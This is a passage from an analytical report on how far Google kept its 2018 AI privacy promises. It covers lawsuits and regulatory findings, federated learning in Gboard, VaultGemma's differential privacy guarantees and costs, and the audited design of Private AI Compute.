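On 1 December 2026, parents and students filed a class action in Texas against Google, Alphabet and the AI laboratory DeepMind over AI in school products. The parents come from eight states and are asking for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products rather than for money, according to News 12's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Lawmakers have also called for investigations, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

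In Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that Google put AI into products that pupils have to use for school, and announced that schools which disable its AI for students will lose access to Google Search. The plaintiffs allege privacy, psychological and economic harms, but the document focuses on compulsion and does not identify a particular misuse of pupils' data.

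That last allegation bears most directly on the 2018 promise. If it is true, a school could refuse Gemini only by giving up Search, an unrelated feature. Parents have even less control, because the school makes the choice for them. But Google's Workspace terms, including the limits on training, also cover its education edition, so the privacy case may turn out to be weaker than the case about choice. The court has not tested any of these claims.

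### The location decision

The strongest official finding against Google on transparency concerns location data, not an AI model. On 21 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its €403 million fine and gave Google six months to bring its processing into line with the GDPR. It had opened the inquiry in February 2020 after complaints from European consumer groups, and examined three features:

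- Web & App Activity, an account setting through which Google records what people do on its services, including their searches and location.
- Location History, which people had to turn on, and which kept a private map of where they went even when they weren't using a Google service.
- Location Accuracy, an Android feature that helps a phone find its position more precisely, whether or not its owner has a Google account.

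The DPC found that Google had not been transparent enough about any of the three. It also found that Google had processed location data unlawfully and unfairly in the first two and had broken the rules on how long to keep it. For Location Accuracy, it found that Google could not show that it had complied. Deputy Commissioner Graham Doyle said people could have been unaware that Google used their location to influence them with ads or infer their interests.

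The Data Protection Commission found Google's processing of Location History data unlawful and unfair, even though users had opted in. It has yet to publish its full reasoning, but the finding probably means that asking for consent first isn't enough if people don't understand what they are agreeing to.

The decision covers 25 May 2018 to 4 February 2020, all but the first two weeks of which came after Google published its AI Principles. If the DPC is right, some of Google's most widely used products fell short during that period of the general privacy principles that the company had just promised to build into its AI. If so, a reader in 2018 had less reason to be reassured by the reference to those principles than the wording suggested, though this doesn't prove that Google treated data for AI in the same way.

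Turning off Keep activity in Gemini doesn't turn off Web & App Activity, which may continue to save location and other data from Google's other services. In some regions, Google may also import a person's calling or texting history from Web & App Activity when they move to Gemini.

In September 2025, a San Francisco jury found that Google had invaded users' privacy by collecting data about their use of other companies' apps after they had turned off the same setting, Web & App Activity. The jury awarded them about $425 million. Google maintained that it respected people's choices and that the data did not identify them. It was again trying to overturn the verdict in April 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google To Judge* (2026). This case was not about AI training either, but the jury's finding is more serious than a complaint about a badly explained default, because these users had found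 the setting and turned it off.

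## Privacy safeguards in the design of the systems

Safeguards built into a system can protect even people who never open a settings page, including people whose words Google took from the web. A privacy setting helps only those who find it, and only if the company respects their choice. Google has worked on built-in safeguards since before 2018, but it uses them in only some of its products.

### Gboard and federated learning

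Google's best example of privacy built into a system's design is Gboard, its phone keyboard. Gboard's next-word suggestions are more accurate if it learns from what people type, including messages to partners and doctors. In April 2017, 14 months before Pichai's post, Google announced that it was testing federated learning in Gboard to train on this text without collecting it.

In federated learning, Google's server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy on the text stored on it and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server averages these changes, updates the model and starts again.

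The server never receives the messages, but the changes can still reveal something about them. If someone often types an unusual surname, for example, the changes from their phone will make the model more likely to predict that name. Google therefore added differential privacy, and its researchers reported in 2023 that all the neural networks Gboard used to predict the next word had this protection.

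Gboard meets the highest standard in the test for architectures because its safeguard is part of a very widely used product. But its models are small enough to run on a phone. Google can't simply copy the design for a model the size of Gemini, which no phone could train.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Imagine training a model twice, once with a particular passage in the data and once without it. Training involves chance, so either run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that, for any set S of possible models,

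P(model in S, with the passage) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two runs swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the passage can change the probabilities, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

Developers do this by changing how the model is trained. Normally, each training step calculates how every passage in a batch should change the model's parameters, then applies the average. In private training, the developer first caps the size of each passage's contribution, so that no unusual passage can change the model much. The developer then adds enough random noise to hide whether any one passage was included. The noise also obscures useful patterns, so private training needs enormous batches, in which patterns shared by many passages add up while the noise stays the same size.

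In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained entirely in this way. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with one billion parameters, trained on the same data as the largest model in Gemma 2, part of Google's Gemma family of openly released models. The data came to 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The team trained VaultGemma on 100,000 batches of about 518,000 passages each, using 2,048 chips. The training guarantees an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

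Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain passage was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. If we ignore delta, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4, which raises them to 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. An observer who started at 50% could get to 88%, so the guarantee is less reassuring when someone already has good reason to suspect the passage was included. These are upper limits for a perfect attack, and a real one would probably reveal much less.

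A delta of one in nine billion is too high by the usual standard, which is to keep delta well below one divided by the number of records, because the training data made up roughly 13 billion passages. This weakness is more theoretical than practical, since adding noise of this kind doesn't occasionally publish a whole record.

### What it leaves unprotected

The guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words. Sinha and colleagues joined and cut documents to fit this length, so a long document could become several passages, each with its own guarantee. They also treated repeated copies as separate. Their sampling could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three was typical for most sources. Each copy adds another epsilon to the limit. The observer's 1% could rise to as much as 36% with two identical copies and 80% with three.

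The same problem arises when a fact is repeated in different words. If someone's home address is on 40 websites and one is left out, the model can still learn it from the other 39 without breaking the guarantee. This is partly deliberate, since a model learns that Paris is the capital of France in the same way. To protect a person fully, Google would have to treat everything about them as one unit, but it doesn't identify whom each web page is about. The task is easier in Gboard, where Google can treat everything from one phone as a unit.

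The team also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised passages from its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or with small differences. They detected no memorisation, but every ordinary Gemma model they compared showed some. This is a good result, though the test looks for copied wording and would miss a private fact that the model had reworded.

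The cost was a large loss of ability, as the percentage scores on four standard tests show:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, trained normally | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
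| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably slightly overstates how much private training reduces a model's usefulness, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of the same three models' writing. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% on average, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, it scored much higher than GPT-2 but nearly nine points below Gemma 3. Accuracy matters for privacy too, because a chatbot can harm people by inventing things about them as well as by leaking true information. The scores don't measure whether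 VaultGemma invents more about private individuals, but if it does, that would weaken the protection it offers them.

### Private AI Compute

While differential privacy protects training data, Private AI Compute, which Google launched in November 2025, protects what people send to a trained model. Google built it for tasks that need more computing power than a phone has but involve data it had previously preferred to process on the device, such as messages or the contents of a screen. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the system was first used to improve Magic Cue, a feature that offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and to let the Recorder app summarise transcripts in more languages.

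Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief, explains how it works:

1. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google but can't read the request.
2. Before sending any personal data, the phone checks a cryptographic key that only approved servers can use.
3. The server handles the request in an enclave, a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's administrators can't look into, and passes it to a Gemini model on specially protected Google chips.
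4. The system returns the answer and discards the data when the session ends.

In the brief, Google promised that the data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". Google hired NCC Group, a security company, to audit the project, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the full summary of the audit, concluded more cautiously that Google had "robustly limited" the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google makes the chips and runs the central system that decides which servers to trust, so it could approve an altered server that copies everything.

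The auditors didn't blame Google for this. Methods of computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for a modern AI model, so the chip has to process the data unencrypted. The auditors thought the system would protect users well against a rogue employee, which is the more likely danger.

The auditors also found that, under certain conditions, someone could use the timing of requests to identify a user. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that the traffic of many users hides any one person. Other faults could let an attacker overload parts of the system.

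The audit excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that provides the enclaves. Anderson and colleagues also sometimes had to rely on Google's word. To check that a crash would not expose users' data, they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed the programs. The audit is strong evidence that Google took the engineering seriously, but it doesn't fully support the words "including Google".

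At launch, Google published digital fingerprints of the server software, but outsiders couldn't inspect the evidence that the servers were running it. By September 2026, Google had also published an updated brief, a tamper-proof public record of the software and the results of an independent audit, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*. Phones will be able to check that the software is unaltered before they send personal data.

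Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced the feature that prompted these changes, a memory that will let an assistant continue a task from one device to another. Google plans to encrypt the memory with keys held only on users' devices, but storing it removes one of the original protections. In 2025, Google pointed out that attackers could not get at past data because the system kept none.

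A similar trade-off appears on the phone. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduces an isolated area for AI assistants that connect a person's emails, messages and calendar. Google designed it to keep the data safe even if an attacker takes over the phone's operating system. The precaution is sensible, but it is needed largely because so much personal information is gathered in one place.

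The ordinary Gemini app, where human reviewers read some of the chats, evidently doesn't offer the protection of Private AI Compute.

### What Google does when it trains Gemini

Google does not appear to have said that it trains its main Gemini models with differential privacy, and it almost certainly did not train the versions released by 2025 that way. In its June 2024 working paper, Google wrote only that differential privacy and federated learning had "the potential to contribute to privacy in AI systems", and that they needed more work to overcome their limitations. More than a year later, VaultGemma was the largest openly released model trained with differential privacy from the start, and it could not match the performance of an ordinary model of its size.

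For Gemini, Google relies mainly on filtering the training data and removing duplicates. Removing duplicates helps because a model is more likely to memorise repeated data. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists deduplication and filtering for safety and quality, but gives no figures for how much personal data these steps removed. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) mentions "privacy" criteria that models have to meet before launch, but doesn't explain them.

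The evidence on results is better. In 2021, researchers, several of them at Google, showed that GPT-2 could reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. Developers have since reduced the problem considerably. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google wrote that its newer models reproduced long passages at a much lower rate than earlier ones, and that it had detected no personal information in the memorised text. Memorisation also fell from one ordinary Gemma model to the next, which Sinha and colleagues attributed to changes in architecture and training.

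Google ran these tests itself, and they can find only the kinds of leak that the testers look for. A differential privacy guarantee also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Still, people have less reason than in 2021 to worry that a model such as Gemini will recite their old forum posts.

### Was it enough to "encourage"?

Google easily kept its promise, as worded, to "encourage architectures with privacy safeguards." It developed federated learning, published VaultGemma's parameters and training method, and offers free software that other developers can use for private training. A defender could add that "encourage" was openly a weak commitment, so nobody should have expected more.

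But in its 2024 working paper, Google applied the phrase to generative AI products, which suggests a stronger commitment. A product can't really encourage an architecture, so the natural meaning is that the product should have an architecture with privacy safeguards.

On that reading, Google partly kept this clause. Gboard counts strongly in its favour, but VaultGemma, Private AI Compute and the Android vault came after Google dropped the promise, so they show only that its practice improved.

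Gemini's main training does not use differential privacy, but it would be unreasonable to count this as a breach of the principle. The technique sets a model's capabilities back five years, so it isn't yet workable for a flagship product.

Google has less excuse with users' chats. It told policymakers in 2024 that it might use conversations to fine-tune Gemini, a later and much smaller stage of training. Developers commonly apply differential privacy only at this stage. Sinha and colleagues criticise that approach because it leaves the web data unprotected, but it would protect the chats. Google could treat all of one user's chats as a unit, much as it does with Gboard. It doesn't seem to have said whether it does this for Gemini or, if not, why.

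The test also includes whether Google assessed the risks before launch. The Data Protection Commission's dealings with Google over Bard and PaLM 2 leave that in doubt.
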